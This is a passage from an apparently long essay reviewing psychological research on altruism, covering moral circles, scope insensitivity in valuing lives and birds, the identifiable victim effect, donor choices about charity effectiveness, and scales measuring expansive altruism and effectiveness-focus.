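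Law's team tested that claim directly and found no support for it. When participants could rate each category freely, liberals, moderates and conservatives all rated the people closest to them highest. Those who cared more about distant beings did not care less about close ones, and *Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the two kinds of concern rose together. When participants had only 100 points to divide, liberals gave slightly less to friends and family than conservatives did, but friends and family still came first in every political group. Law told Dolan that political ideology often explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in concern for distant beings.

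The claim about inverted priorities looks wrong on this evidence, but it's less clear whether caring about more beings means caring less about those close to us. Some respondents rate everything highly, which would make concern for close and distant beings rise together even if most other people faced a trade-off. The 100-point task forces a trade-off because points given to one group can't go to another. In practice, the answer depends on the kind of concern. A father can come to believe that a stranger's child matters as much as his own without loving his own any less, but he can't spend the same evening caring for both.

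How people divide the units also shows how far most of them are from impartiality. Suppose someone gives 10 units to her family of five and the other 90 to everyone else in the world. If the units are a currency, each relative gets about 180 million times as much as each stranger, even though the split looks extremely universalist. An impartial spender would give her family almost nothing. Some respondents may instead have treated the units as strength of feeling, in which case the per-person comparison doesn't apply.

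### Concern without sacrifice

Someone might grant moral standing to every sentient being yet be unwilling to give up anything for strangers or animals. Her score on the Moral Expansiveness Scale depends on whether she thinks she has an obligation to them. If she thinks she has none, she should put them in the fringes. With her family and friends in the inner circle and plants and the environment outside, she would score 30, lower than nearly nine in ten of Kirkland and colleagues' participants. If she accepts an obligation to them but fails to act on it, she should put every sentient being in the inner circle and would score 72, near the very top. The wording of the rings helps to identify people who deny the obligation, but not those who accept it and fail to act.

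Crimston and colleagues found that people with higher scores were more willing to make sacrifices. In one study, participants imagined a dictator who would wipe out a group, such as people from their hometown, prisoners, chimpanzees or coral reefs, unless someone volunteered to die instead. Participants said how many of the group would have to be at risk before they would volunteer, and could answer that they never would. After accounting for 17 other measures, including empathy, religiosity and the wish to look good, the researchers found that a score one standard deviation higher went with a willingness to die 0.16 standard deviations higher. Higher scorers were also more willing to donate an imaginary kidney or part of an imaginary inheritance, and in a later study they were more likely to volunteer their time. The last result is the most convincing because the sacrifice was real. Still,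 with a link of this size, many people with wide moral circles could still do very little.

Research on children also suggests that a broad sense of duty and a willingness to give can develop separately. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which children aged five to ten heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen over, and judged whether a bystander had to help. In Germany and the United States, younger children thought that parents, friends and strangers all had to help, while older ones thought that only parents did. In India and Japan, older children generally still thought that friends and strangers had to help, and in Uganda they were even more likely to think so than younger children were. But children become more likely to give their own stickers to strangers as they get older, so an older American child may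 be more willing than a younger one to give to strangers, but less likely to think that people have a duty to help them.

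## Whether the number of people helped makes a difference

Someone who includes strangers, animals and future people in her moral circle may still be no more willing to help ten thousand of them than to help ten. Scope sensitivity is how much the number matters to a person. Psychologists and economists have studied it for decades, mostly by comparing the average answers of groups. The averages suggest that numbers matter far less than they would if people valued every life equally, but they show very little about how many people are exceptions.

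### An exponent for concern

A simple formula for the value that someone places on helping n people is

V(n) = nᵇ

where helping one person has a value of 1. If b = 1, each person helped adds as much value as the one before, so helping a hundred people is a hundred times as good as helping one. If b = 0, the number makes no difference. The table shows what several exponents imply.

| b | Value of helping 10 | Value of helping 100 | Value of helping 1 million |
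|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, model the help someone would give to N victims as X × N^b, where X is the help they would give to a single victim. X measures generosity and b measures scope sensitivity, and a person can be high in one and low in the other. A man who would give 5 cents to save one life and $5 to save a hundred has b = 1, while a woman who would give $500 in either case has b = 0. She is much more generous, but he would give more than she would if the number of lives passed 10,000.

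A low b isn't always a mistake. The philosopher John Taurek argued that one person's survival can't be added to another's, and that someone who can save either one person or fifty should flip a coin so that everybody has the same chance. His view implies b = 0. A b above 1 may also be defensible. Dickert and colleagues suggest that once a disaster threatens the survival of a whole group, each further life at risk might reasonably count for more than the last.

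### 2,000 birds or 200,000

The best-known evidence on scope sensitivity is about birds. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the government to estimate the damage through contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask people what they would pay for things nobody sells. Economists want these surveys to measure willingness to pay, which *Contingent Valuation* defines as the most a person would give up to obtain an improvement. Exxon hired researchers to test whether such surveys work.

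Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in and around Atlanta. The shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were dying in waste-oil ponds in the Central Flyway, a migration route far from Atlanta, and that wire nets over the ponds would prevent the deaths. Oil companies would pass on the cost of the nets through higher prices, and the questionnaire asked shoppers the most their household would agree to pay each year. Shoppers received one of three versions at random, which differed only in whether the nets would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

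The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Comparing the first average with the last gives the exponent:

88 / 80 = (200,000 / 2,000)ᵇ = 100ᵇ, so b = log 1.1 / log 100 ≈ 0.02

The first group offered about 4 cents a bird and the last about a twentieth of a cent. If b had been 1, the last group would have offered $8,000. Individual answers varied a lot, but allowing for the resulting sampling error, b probably lies between −0.05 and 0.10. The researchers got similar results when they asked other shoppers about centres that would limit the damage from small oil spills alone, or from both small and large ones.

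The researchers left out 29% of the answers in the bird study because the shoppers gave no amount, answered zero out of objection to the question, or named implausibly large sums. The results were much the same when the researchers put the statistical outliers back in. Mall shoppers don't represent the public, but random assignment made the three groups comparable, which is enough for this kind of test.

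Each shopper saw only one number of birds, so the exponent of 0.02 does not describe any individual, and some shoppers may have been highly scope-sensitive. One who would pay 20 cents for 2,000 birds and $20 for 200,000 would have looked ordinary in the data. Another who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would have had to offer $8,000 for 200,000 at the same rate, and the researchers discarded any answer above a quarter of the household's income. Averages need this sort of cleaning, but it can remove the scope-sensitive altruists one is trying to count.

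### Why the number might have so little effect

One explanation is that people respond to a mental picture. A shopper reads the question, imagines a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and names an amount of money that matches how much the image upsets her. The number of birds doesn't change the picture, so it doesn't change the amount. Dickert and colleagues note that people may imagine a vivid, typical victim in this way when a number is too large to picture.

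In a second account, the number does affect feeling, but less and less as it grows. People notice the difference between one candle and two more easily than between 101 and 102, and something similar may happen with lives. With b = 0.5, the hundredth life saved adds only about a twentieth as much value as the first. Caviola, Schubert and Greene, in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, suggest that people may value lives using mental processes that evolved for goods such as food, where the tenth helping really is worth less than the first. Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, argue that large numbers fail to produce the emotion people need in order to act. People may also suppress their feelings when the suffering seems overwhelming, which could even make b negative.

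People may also think in proportions. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that participants judged saving a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. In one comparison, participants thought it better to save 4,500 people in a refugee camp of 11,000 than 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. A proportion is easier to judge than a count. Most people can tell at once that saving 80% of those in danger is good, but they need something to compare it with before they can say the same of saving 80 people. Caviola and colleagues add that saving a few people out of a vast number can feel like a "drop in the bucket", even though each person saved gains as much as anyone else would.

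The remaining explanation is that people run out of money. Desvousges and colleagues' own equations show how far this could go. If the benefit of money is logarithmic, the most that a household would pay (W) depends on its income (y) and on the value it places on saving the birds (m):

m = −ln(1 − W / y)

Suppose that a household earning $40,000 would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds. If it values every bird equally, the same rate would come to $8,000 for 200,000 birds, and its limited income would lower that to roughly $7,260. That reduction is less than a tenth, so limited income can't explain an answer of $88. A small budget for wildlife could, because a household that sets aside $100 a year for it might offer most of that money for either number of birds.

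What people would do with much more money depends on which explanation is right. A household limited only by having $100 to spend on wildlife might give more to save more birds if it had $100 million. Someone who pictures a single bird when deciding how much to give would presumably still ignore the number of birds.

### The dispute over failed scope tests

Economic theory holds that people should be willing to pay more for more of something they want. Desvousges considered this a simple test and was surprised when the bird survey failed it. Critics of contingent valuation concluded that such surveys don't measure what people value. In 1993, an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration decided that these surveys would have to pass a scope test, in which separate groups consider different amounts of damage and those considering more damage have to be willing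 to pay more.

Defenders of the method reply that careful design can solve many of its problems, and the bird study's trial runs show how easily a survey can go wrong. Many people who tested early versions of the questionnaires estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. People estimating the price of wire netting had no reason to give a different answer for more birds. Others worried that children might fall into the ponds, so they were offering to pay partly for children's safety. The researchers changed the wording to deal with both problems, but people filled in the questionnaire in 10 to 12 minutes during a shopping trip, and many other misunderstandings may have remained. About one shopper in six did not give a number.

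It is also possible that the surveys worked and people really value 2,000 birds about as much as 200,000. A shopper might care whether oil companies clean up after themselves, or whether waterfowl survive as a population, without caring how many individual birds die. Her answer would then reflect a real preference, but it would be weak evidence of how she would treat people.

Exxon had an obvious interest in discrediting the surveys. Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the study, says the company did not influence the choice of topics or the methods. Although surveys had improved over two decades, he wrote in a foreword to the 2010 edition that it was still difficult to establish whether answers in contingent valuation respond to scope.

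The economists' test is also much easier to pass than a test of impartial altruism would be, because it requires only that b be above 0. With b = 0.2, people would pay two and a half times as much to save a hundred times as many birds. That would comfortably pass a reasonably large scope test, even though they would be paying one-fortieth as much per bird. Even if every future survey passed, that would not show that people value lives equally.

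### One option at a time, or both together

Boyle thinks participants in the bird study had a hard task. Each person saw one number with nothing to compare it to, whereas shoppers in a market can compare alternatives. Psychologists call judging one option on its own "separate evaluation". In "joint evaluation", people see two or more options side by side.

For example, a woman who gets a letter asking her to help protect 300 children from malaria might send $40. She might well have sent the same amount if the letter had said 3,000 children, because she has no idea how many children such an appeal usually helps. If she got both letters on the same morning, the difference in numbers would be hard to miss.

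Schubert and Caviola report that people are more sensitive to numbers in joint evaluation, when they compare options side by side. They contrast this with a study in which Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked separate groups about cleaning up polluted lakes in one region of Ontario, in another region, or in the whole province, and the groups' answers differed little. Boyle cites a study by Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato, who found more scope sensitivity when people chose between alternatives than in a parallel contingent valuation survey. But he warns that choice experiments may overstate what people would really pay by even more than other surveys do.

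Even when people can compare options side by side, some do not choose to increase aid in proportion to the number of people in need. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 people recruited at the University of Vienna to imagine distributing food aid in a village, and showed them graphs of three plans. As the number of people in need grew, total spending rose proportionally under the first plan, rose more and more slowly under the second, and fell under the third. Nobody chose the third plan. The reported statistics imply that about 31 participants chose the first and about 10 chose the second.

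The participants then chose between two food projects that the researchers assumed to cost the same. One would save 102 of the 115 people at risk of starvation, and the other 105 of 247. Of the 36 people whose choices entered the analysis, about 24 preferred the first project, which saved fewer people but a higher proportion of those at risk. At least 14 people must therefore have endorsed the proportional plan and then chosen to save 102 people instead of 105.

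Schubert and Caviola take the popularity of the proportional plan as a sign that scope neglect is an intuitive bias that goes against people's considered judgments. That may be right for many people, but the food projects suggest that agreeing with a principle is easier than noticing when it applies. Some participants may also have thought that saving nearly everyone in a community mattered much more than saving three extra lives. Dickert and colleagues report that in other research, pointing out the trade-off between proportions and absolute numbers didn't seem to change people's preferences, so inattention probably isn't the whole explanation.

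Separate evaluation is the better guide to everyday giving, because appeals for help usually arrive one at a time. Joint evaluation is more like deciding how to use a very large fortune, because someone with that much money would have time to compare the options and would probably have advisers to set them out. But joint evaluation also draws attention to the number of people helped, which is often the only difference between the options, and some participants may respond to it because they can tell what the researcher is interested in.

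### One victim or many

Some psychologists have made the stronger claim that people help less when there are more victims. This claim has often been linked to the identifiable victim effect. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, describe the effect as a widespread belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than to save an equal number of unidentified ("statistical") ones. The standard example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received more than $700,000 in donations.

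The identifiable victim effect differs from scope insensitivity because people can prefer victims with names and faces even when the numbers are equal. *The "identified victim" effect* reports experiments that varied both the number of victims (one or a group of eight) and whether the description included identifying details such as a picture. A single victim attracted considerably more money when identified, but the details made much less difference for the group. This fits the idea that people respond to a mental picture of one individual.

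Later studies have found much weaker evidence that people give more help to identified victims. When other researchers repeated one of these experiments with 2,003 Americans, they found no evidence that people would give more to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. A meta-analysis that pooled 41 results found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help given. The effect was most reliable for a single victim, and for appeals with features such as a photograph of a child in poverty.

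In another well-known study, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave more to one identified victim than to statistical victims, and that adding statistics to the victim's story reduced donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Maier and colleagues repeated the study and found no support for this effect either. Their best estimate was that identification explained none of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.3%.

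The meta-analysis and this failed replication are compatible. The meta-analysis's correlation of 0.05 means that identifying the victim explains about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help, which is just inside the range that Maier and colleagues couldn't rule out. The effect may be tiny or nonexistent, but either way it can't explain much of why people neglect numbers.

The claim that groups receive less help than individuals has more support. *Helping one or helping many?* pooled 95 samples from 41 studies, with 13,259 participants, and found that help tended to fall as the group of victims grew. Slovic, in *Valuing life*, still argued in 2024 that a life loses its value in people's eyes when it is one of many in a larger tragedy. But journals have tended to publish striking results more readily than null ones. That tendency and the failed replications are reasons to suspect that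 the true decline is smaller than the published one.

Researchers sometimes cite disasters as real-world evidence of scope neglect. Dickert and colleagues compare the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which affected about 3 million people and attracted more than $3 billion in aid, with that year's floods in Pakistan, which affected about 20 million and attracted $2.2 billion. Haiti attracted about nine times as much aid per person affected. However, the earthquake killed far more people, and being "affected" by an earthquake can mean something very different from being affected by a flood, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from scope neglect.

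None of the failed replications shows that people are scope-sensitive. If donors give the same amount to eight children as to one, compassion hasn't dropped, but giving hasn't risen with the number of children either (b = 0). The replications are therefore evidence against the stronger claim that compassion falls as more people need help, but not against the weaker claim that help rises much more slowly than the number of people who need it.

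### How many people respond in proportion

There is no good estimate of how many people value lives in proportion to their number. Most studies show each participant a single number and compare the averages of different groups, but measuring an individual's exponent requires several answers from the same person. If a woman would give $10 to save one child, $25 to save ten and $62 to save a hundred, her b is about 0.4. Researchers could calculate b for each respondent and report how many are close to 1, but they would have to ask the questions far enough apart that people didn't simply scale up their first answer. Some fundraising methods encourage this scaling. In "unit asking", donors say what they would give to help one person before they say what they would give to help the whole group. Dickert and colleagues suggest that this leads donors to notice the inconsistency and raise their second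 answer. If a person's exponent is higher only because of such a prompt, it may fall again by the next appeal.

Dickert and colleagues' small study gives a rough idea of how much the answer depends on the method. About three-quarters of the participants chose the proportional plan, but only a third chose the project that saved more lives. Anyone with b = 1 should prefer to save 105 people at the same cost, so at most a third of the participants were consistent, unless some misread the question. The true share could be far lower, because people who respond only weakly to numbers would also choose that project if they ignored proportions. With 36 participants, chance could have moved the result to anywhere between about a fifth and a half. Most of the participants were also young and had some connection with one university.

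Culture seems to affect how people respond to groups in need. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll's *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions* found that Western Israelis were more willing to help a single identified victim than a group with the same need, but Bedouin participants were not. In a second study, people with more collectivist values, which emphasise the group over the individual, were more likely to contribute to a group of victims. This suggests that a preference for single victims is not universal. It doesn't show that the Bedouin participants were close to b = 1, since they could still have given a group no more than they gave one person.

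Skill with numbers could matter too, because donors who want to help as many people as possible still have to work out which option does that. Caviola and colleagues report that many donors think a charity that saves one life for certain is more effective than one with a 10% chance of saving 100 lives, although the second would save ten on average. A donor who makes this mistake might value every life equally but be bad at probability. She would look scope-insensitive on a test of behaviour. Teaching her the arithmetic might be enough to change her choice, but it wouldn't sway a donor who understands the numbers and doesn't think they matter.

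## Choosing the option that does the most good

For about $100, a donor can save someone in a poor country from trachoma, a disease that causes blindness. Training one guide dog for a blind person costs about $50,000. Caviola and colleagues use this comparison to show how much the good done per dollar can vary. A person can be scope-sensitive without choosing the option that does the most good, and the reverse is also possible. A woman who loves guide dogs might give twice as much for two dogs as for one, even though the price of each dog could have saved the sight of 500 people. A man who gives $20 a month no matter how many people need help is not scope-sensitive, but he might always send the money where it does the most good.

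Many donors do not know which charities do the most good, and choosing one of those charities can mean passing over a cause they love. Psychologists therefore distinguish mistaken beliefs about effectiveness from competing preferences, such as a wish to support the local hospital.

### How much donors think charities differ

Caviola, Schubert, Teperman and colleagues (2020), in *Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness*, asked people to compare the best charities for the world's poorest people with average ones. Among 168 Americans, the median estimate was that the best do between 1.5 and 2 times as much good per dollar, depending on the wording of the question. Students at Oxford University gave a median of 2, effective altruists 50, and 45 experts on global poverty 100, though the experts' figure is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Three-quarters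 of the experts said at least 14, while three-quarters of the ordinary respondents said 4 or less.

People generally believe it when they are told that the best charities are far more effective than average ones, but how much this changes their choices depends on the task. In one experiment, 423 Americans imagined donating $100, either all to the more effective of two similar health charities or split 60–40 between them. Of those who read that the best charities are 1.5 times as effective as average ones, 38% gave everything to the more effective charity, compared with 56% of those who read that the best are 100 times as effective.

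Another experiment produced a much larger effect. Participants had $100 to give to one of five real charities, knowing that one was among the best and the other four were average. They could spend $50 of the money to find out which was best. If the best charity is only 1.5 times as effective as the others, paying to identify it does about a third less good than giving $100 to a charity picked at random. If it is 100 times as effective, paying does about 2.4 times as much good on average. Only 15% paid in the first case, but 60% did in the second. Many people can evidently take effectiveness into account when they understand the stakes and have no favourite among the charities. But the researchers donated only $100 in total, in line with participants' average choices, so little real money was involved.

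### Separating beliefs from preferences

In *The many obstacles to effective giving*, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) gave 404 Americans six choices between a more and a less effective way to donate. Only some participants read an explanation of which option did more good. Within each group, some said where they would donate and others said which option they thought was more effective. The table shows their average answers, from 1 (definitely the less effective option) to 7 (definitely the more effective one).

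| Less effective option | Would donate, uninformed | Would donate, informed | Thinks more effective, uninformed | Thinks more effective, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity with low overheads | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Local charity | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Disaster relief | 2.8 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Saving fewer lives for certain | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Splitting the gift | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
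| Helping one identified victim | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Ignorance and preferences both play a part in all six choices, but in different proportions. The explanation changed where some people donated, so preferences aren't the whole problem, but neither is ignorance, because some people didn't donate to the option they thought was more effective.

Aversion to overheads (what a charity spends on administration) comes mostly from a mistaken belief. Uninformed participants assumed that a charity with high overheads must do less good, although overheads also pay for good staff and careful evaluation. Explaining this moved donations by nearly three points. Some of the aversion remains, which fits an earlier finding. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014), participants who compared two charities side by side based their donations on cost-effectiveness,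 but also seemed to value low overheads for their own sake.

Favouring a local charity depends more on preference. Informed participants thought the foreign charity was clearly more effective but were still slightly more inclined to give to the local one. The identified-victim choice is the clearest case of this, since participants knew from the start that helping several people would do more good.

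Almost everyone in the study said they wanted their donations to do the greatest good for the largest number of people, with an average agreement of 6.1 out of 7. Stronger agreement went with considerably more effective choices among people who had read the explanations (*r* = 0.52), but with slightly less effective choices among those who had not (*r* = −0.19). People can therefore sincerely want to do the most good without their choices showing it, because they don't know how. But in a follow-up study with 199 people, the correlations among informed participants were weaker, ranging from 0 to 0.41 across the six choices, so the wish at best moderately predicts what informed people choose.

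Caviola and colleagues also asked 297 Americans to give an imaginary $1,000 to any charity in the world. Of the 141 who received no guidance, none picked a charity that a panel of five experts judged highly effective. The other 156 read about GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and received a link to its recommendations, and 40% of them picked a highly effective charity. When asked which charity was the most effective in the world, 60 of the 156 named a highly effective one, and 48 of those 60 also chose to give to a highly effective one. The other 12 felt strongly attached to the charity they gave to.

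Four in five of the people who accepted the evidence acted on it, which suggests that beliefs are the main obstacle. But 96 of the 156 people did not name a highly effective charity even when shown the recommendations. The researchers suspect that people tend to reject evidence that their favourite charity is not among the best. If so, some of the apparent ignorance reflects a preference for that charity.

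Effective altruists did much better. Without guidance, 34 of 40 directed the $1,000 to a highly effective charity. But all five experts were involved in the effective altruism movement, and the participants came from its newsletter and Facebook group, so the two groups may have agreed partly because they had read the same recommendations.

### When the ratings are in plain view

In *Impediments to effective altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) asked 401 people to imagine having $250 either to donate or to invest. Donors chose among 18 charities and investors among 18 stocks, in six categories such as cancer, education and food. Each option had a score out of 100 for the good it did or the return it gave, presented as coming from a website known for its accuracy. The researchers assigned the scores at random, so no category was better overall. Only 32% of donors chose the top-rated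 charity, while 50% of investors chose the top-rated stock.

Some of the 32% were probably lucky. Someone who went straight to her favourite category and took its highest-rated charity would have picked the best of all 18 one time in six. Suppose that a share *p* of donors always choose the top rating and everyone else follows their favourite category:

0.32 = p + (1 − p) × 1/6, so p ≈ 0.19

In a version with only three charities, 46% chose the best. If the others ignored the ratings, they would have had a one-in-three chance of picking it, which also gives a *p* of about 19%.

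This estimate of one in five could be too low or too high. By the same calculation, only 40% to 46% of investors were determined to get the best return. Nearly everyone presumably prefers more money to less, so many participants must have been inattentive or sceptical of the ratings, and the true share of donors who put effectiveness first could be up to twice as large. The estimate could be too high because the charities were little more than names with numbers attached, and the money was imaginary. Berman and colleagues expect people to rely more on their feelings when they face vivid appeals in real life.

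A milder interest in effectiveness was much more common. When participants could sort the list by either rating or category, 68% of donors sorted it by rating, so at least half of those people looked at the best charities first and then chose something else. In another experiment, the website always sorted charities by category, and only 22% chose the top-rated one, barely more than the 17% expected by chance. Many donors apparently prefer effective charities so weakly that a change of page layout can stop them from choosing one.

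People care more about effectiveness when choosing between charities within a cause than when choosing between causes. Berman and colleagues found that participants were more likely to choose the best option when the charities did similar work. Someone who has decided to fight cancer may look for the best cancer charity without considering whether a malaria charity would do more good. Donors to animal charities also favour some species over others. Schubert and Caviola describe an experiment in which people divided $100 between a charity for dogs and one for pigs, and gave an average of $69 to the dog charity. They also cite an estimate that 95% of American donations to animal charities go to organisations for companion animals and 3% to those for farmed animals.

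People's choices also depend on whose money they think they are spending. Berman and colleagues asked 419 people in the United Kingdom to fund one of three medical research departments. Arthritis had the highest rating, followed by heart disease and then cancer, which the researchers expected to be the most appealing. Some participants imagined being private donors, and others imagined being the research centre's president and having to allocate its surplus. The presidents had about twice the donors' odds of choosing a higher-rated department. Without the ratings, the two groups chose similarly. Very rich people might therefore use their money more effectively if they saw themselves as its stewards instead of its owners.

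### Donors outside the laboratory

Surveys of donors suggest that few look for the most effective charity. Schubert and Caviola cite the 2015 *Money for Good* report, for which the consulting firm Camber Collective surveyed American donors. Only 38% had done any research before donating, 9% had compared several charities, and 13% planned to support different charities the following year. Caviola and colleagues give similar numbers for a survey of 3,000 American donors, in which 33% had researched the charities they considered and 9% said they gave based on relative effectiveness.

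These figures are more than a decade old and come from donors' own reports, which probably overstate how much research they did. Some of the 9% who compared charities may have compared only their overheads. But donors' lack of research is weak evidence that they don't care about effectiveness. Someone who thinks the best charity is 1.5 times as good as the average one has little reason to spend an evening looking for it. Similarly, most people in the five-charity experiment sensibly refused to pay for information they thought was worth little.

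Field experiments avoid relying on self-reports. *The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2017) reports an experiment with a charity's letters to its previous donors. Every letter included a story about someone the charity had helped, and some also included scientific evidence of its impact. On average, adding the evidence did not change how many people gave or how much. But it made people who had previously given large amounts more likely to give, and increased how much they gave, while making those who had given small amounts less likely to give.

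Karlan and Wood think the charity had two kinds of donors. Some want to achieve something for the recipients and respond well to evidence. Others give for the "warm glow" of having done a good deed, which analytical information spoils. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary from a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, adds that infrequent donors did not respond significantly either way, perhaps because they were less likely to read the letters.

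If there are two kinds of donors, as this explanation holds, the people who respond to evidence give a disproportionately large share of the money. But opposite effects in two subgroups can arise by chance when the overall effect is zero, and large donors may differ from small ones in income, age and familiarity with the charity. The letter also gave evidence that one charity worked but did not compare it with others. A donor could be pleased to learn that her favourite charity is effective without caring whether another does more good.

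### Some for the best charity, some for the other

People who can divide a donation between two charities usually do. *Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* includes an experiment in which 515 Americans divided $100 between one of the best charities and an average one. Those told that the best charity was 1.5 times as effective gave it $65 on average, and those told it was 100 times as effective gave it $70, which was not a statistically significant difference. At that ratio, the $30 given to the average charity did as much good as 30 cents would have done at the best one.

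People are more likely to be splitting their money to be fair to both charities than to be giving in proportion to how good each one is. Proportional giving would produce a split of $60 and $40 when one charity is 1.5 times as good as the other, which is fairly close to what people chose. But at a ratio of 100 it would give the better charity $99, so it can't explain the $70. In a similar experiment, participants gave the better charity only about half the money after reading that it was 100 times as effective. They gave it $64 if they also read that most people believe the ratio is 1.5, which suggests that the number 100 means little to people who have nothing to compare it with.

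An average can't show how many people cared mainly about effectiveness. Gifts to the better charity averaged $70, with a standard deviation of $24. Those figures roughly fit 40% of people giving it everything and the rest splitting the money equally, but they also roughly fit 60% giving it $90 and the rest giving it $40, with nobody giving everything. Neither charity was the donor's own favourite, so donors had less reason to hold money back from the better one than they would in real life.

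Fundraisers can appeal to both motives with *donation bundling*, in which a donor divides one gift between a favourite charity and a highly effective one. A donor who accepts gives effectiveness some weight but may not be willing to give up her favourite for it, so the number of people who accept a bundle would be a poor estimate of how many would choose the effective charity alone. The experiments on splitting and on ratings both suggest that a weak preference for effectiveness is common, perhaps the norm among people who have clear information, but that a preference strong enough to override a favourite cause is much rarer. The ratings experiments suggest that about one donor in five has this stronger preference, and far fewer seem to act on it without prompting.

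### Loyalty and gratitude

Many of these studies treat giving to a less effective charity as a failure, but some donors may be acting on a considered moral view. For example, a widower might give to the hospice that looked after his wife. He may know that the same money would save lives if he spent it on malaria nets, and still think he owes the hospice something he doesn't owe strangers. He has made no factual mistake, so correcting his beliefs wouldn't change where he gives. He may not be giving for a warm glow either. He might find the annual cheque painful to write and think less of himself if he stopped.

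People apparently tend to think that donors should follow their attachments, even when another charity would do more good. Berman and colleagues asked 404 people about Mary, who was choosing between a charity that feeds children in Africa and one that trains homeless people in her own community. When Mary felt connected to local causes, participants on average said she should give locally, although they thought the African charity would do more good. When she felt connected to distant causes, they said she should give to the African charity. Schubert and Caviola's explanation is that most people see charity as praiseworthy but optional, and so think donors may choose freely where to give.

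Some philosophers object that people who decide to help must do so as effectively as possible, even if they had no duty to help. For example, a volunteer who drives to a flooded village with six empty seats shouldn't bring back only one passenger when six are waiting, even though she didn't have to go. The objection is less convincing if she has to choose between six strangers and her brother, and the widower would say that his choice is more like hers in that case.

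Loyalty and gratitude can justify only some of the choices in these experiments. They might explain why someone supports a hospice, a home town or the fight against a disease that killed a friend, but not why people avoid overheads or divide money between two charities they have never heard of. They also fit poorly with participants' statements that they want to do the greatest good for the largest number, though many people may agree with that principle without noticing that it rules out favouring a hospice out of loyalty or gratitude.

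The widower shouldn't count among people who put effectiveness first, whether or not he is right. But his reasons for giving affect what he would do with more money. A hospice can use only so much, and he could eventually feel that he had given enough in return for its help. If he had a thousand times his present wealth, he might endow the hospice and send the rest wherever it did the most good, or he might find many other causes to be loyal to.

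## People who are both altruistic and focused on effectiveness

To count the people who are both altruistic and focused on effectiveness, researchers have to measure both traits in the same individuals, because some people have only one. Some donate every year, but not where their money would save the most lives. Others would pick the most effective charity if they had to choose one, but they rarely give to any. In the main attempt to measure both traits together, 14% of a sample of American online workers scored at least 5 out of 7 on both. A score of 5 means only mild agreement, and far fewer people seem ready to act on it.

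### Two scales of six statements

Lucius Caviola and other psychologists developed scales for expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus in ten studies. They began with a long list of statements about the moral side of effective altruism. They dropped statements that did not predict whether people agreed with the movement's principles, wanted to learn more about it or would change careers to have more impact. Finally, they gave the remaining statements to Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used factor analysis to find sets of statements that people tended to answer similarly.

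One set combined generosity with a wide moral circle. People who said they would give up their own money or time also tended to care about animals and future generations, so the researchers treated these attitudes as a single trait, expansive altruism. Respondents rate its six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In paraphrase, they are:

- Once my family's basic needs are met, I want to use a lot of my money or time to make the world better.
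- I would make large sacrifices for needy strangers I will never meet.
- People in rich countries ought to give away a substantial part of their income.
- I would switch careers if doing so let me improve the lives of people in need.
- The well-being of people thousands of years from now deserves a lot of emphasis, even compared with that of people today.
- Suffering matters about equally, whatever species the sufferer belongs to.

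For the effectiveness-focus scale, respondents imagine that they already intend to do good with a limited amount of time or money, and that the stakes are high. They then rate six statements about how to choose between options. One is that helping one person is less valuable than helping two people by the same amount each. Another is that a large group should usually come before a small one, even if that seems unfair. The most demanding is that it would be wrong to do only some good when another option would do much more.

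People can score well on either scale without meeting a strict standard of impartiality or scope sensitivity. Someone who strongly agreed with the first four statements about expansive altruism and strongly disagreed with the last two would score (7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 5, though she might give animals and distant generations almost no weight. The researchers didn't want to require complete impartiality or extreme sacrifice, so they didn't rely on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. In their view, an effective altruist can give away 10% of her income and still put her loved ones first.

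Anyone who is even slightly scope-sensitive should agree that helping two people is better than helping one. Because respondents imagine that they have already decided to do good, someone who never gives anything away can get the maximum score for effectiveness-focus.

The average score was 4.4 on both scales, slightly above the neutral midpoint of 4, with a standard deviation of 1.1. These averages depend heavily on the wording. The scales' developers say they chose statements that spell out the uncomfortable trade-offs because a large majority of people support effectiveness in the abstract. The same people would have scored higher on milder statements.

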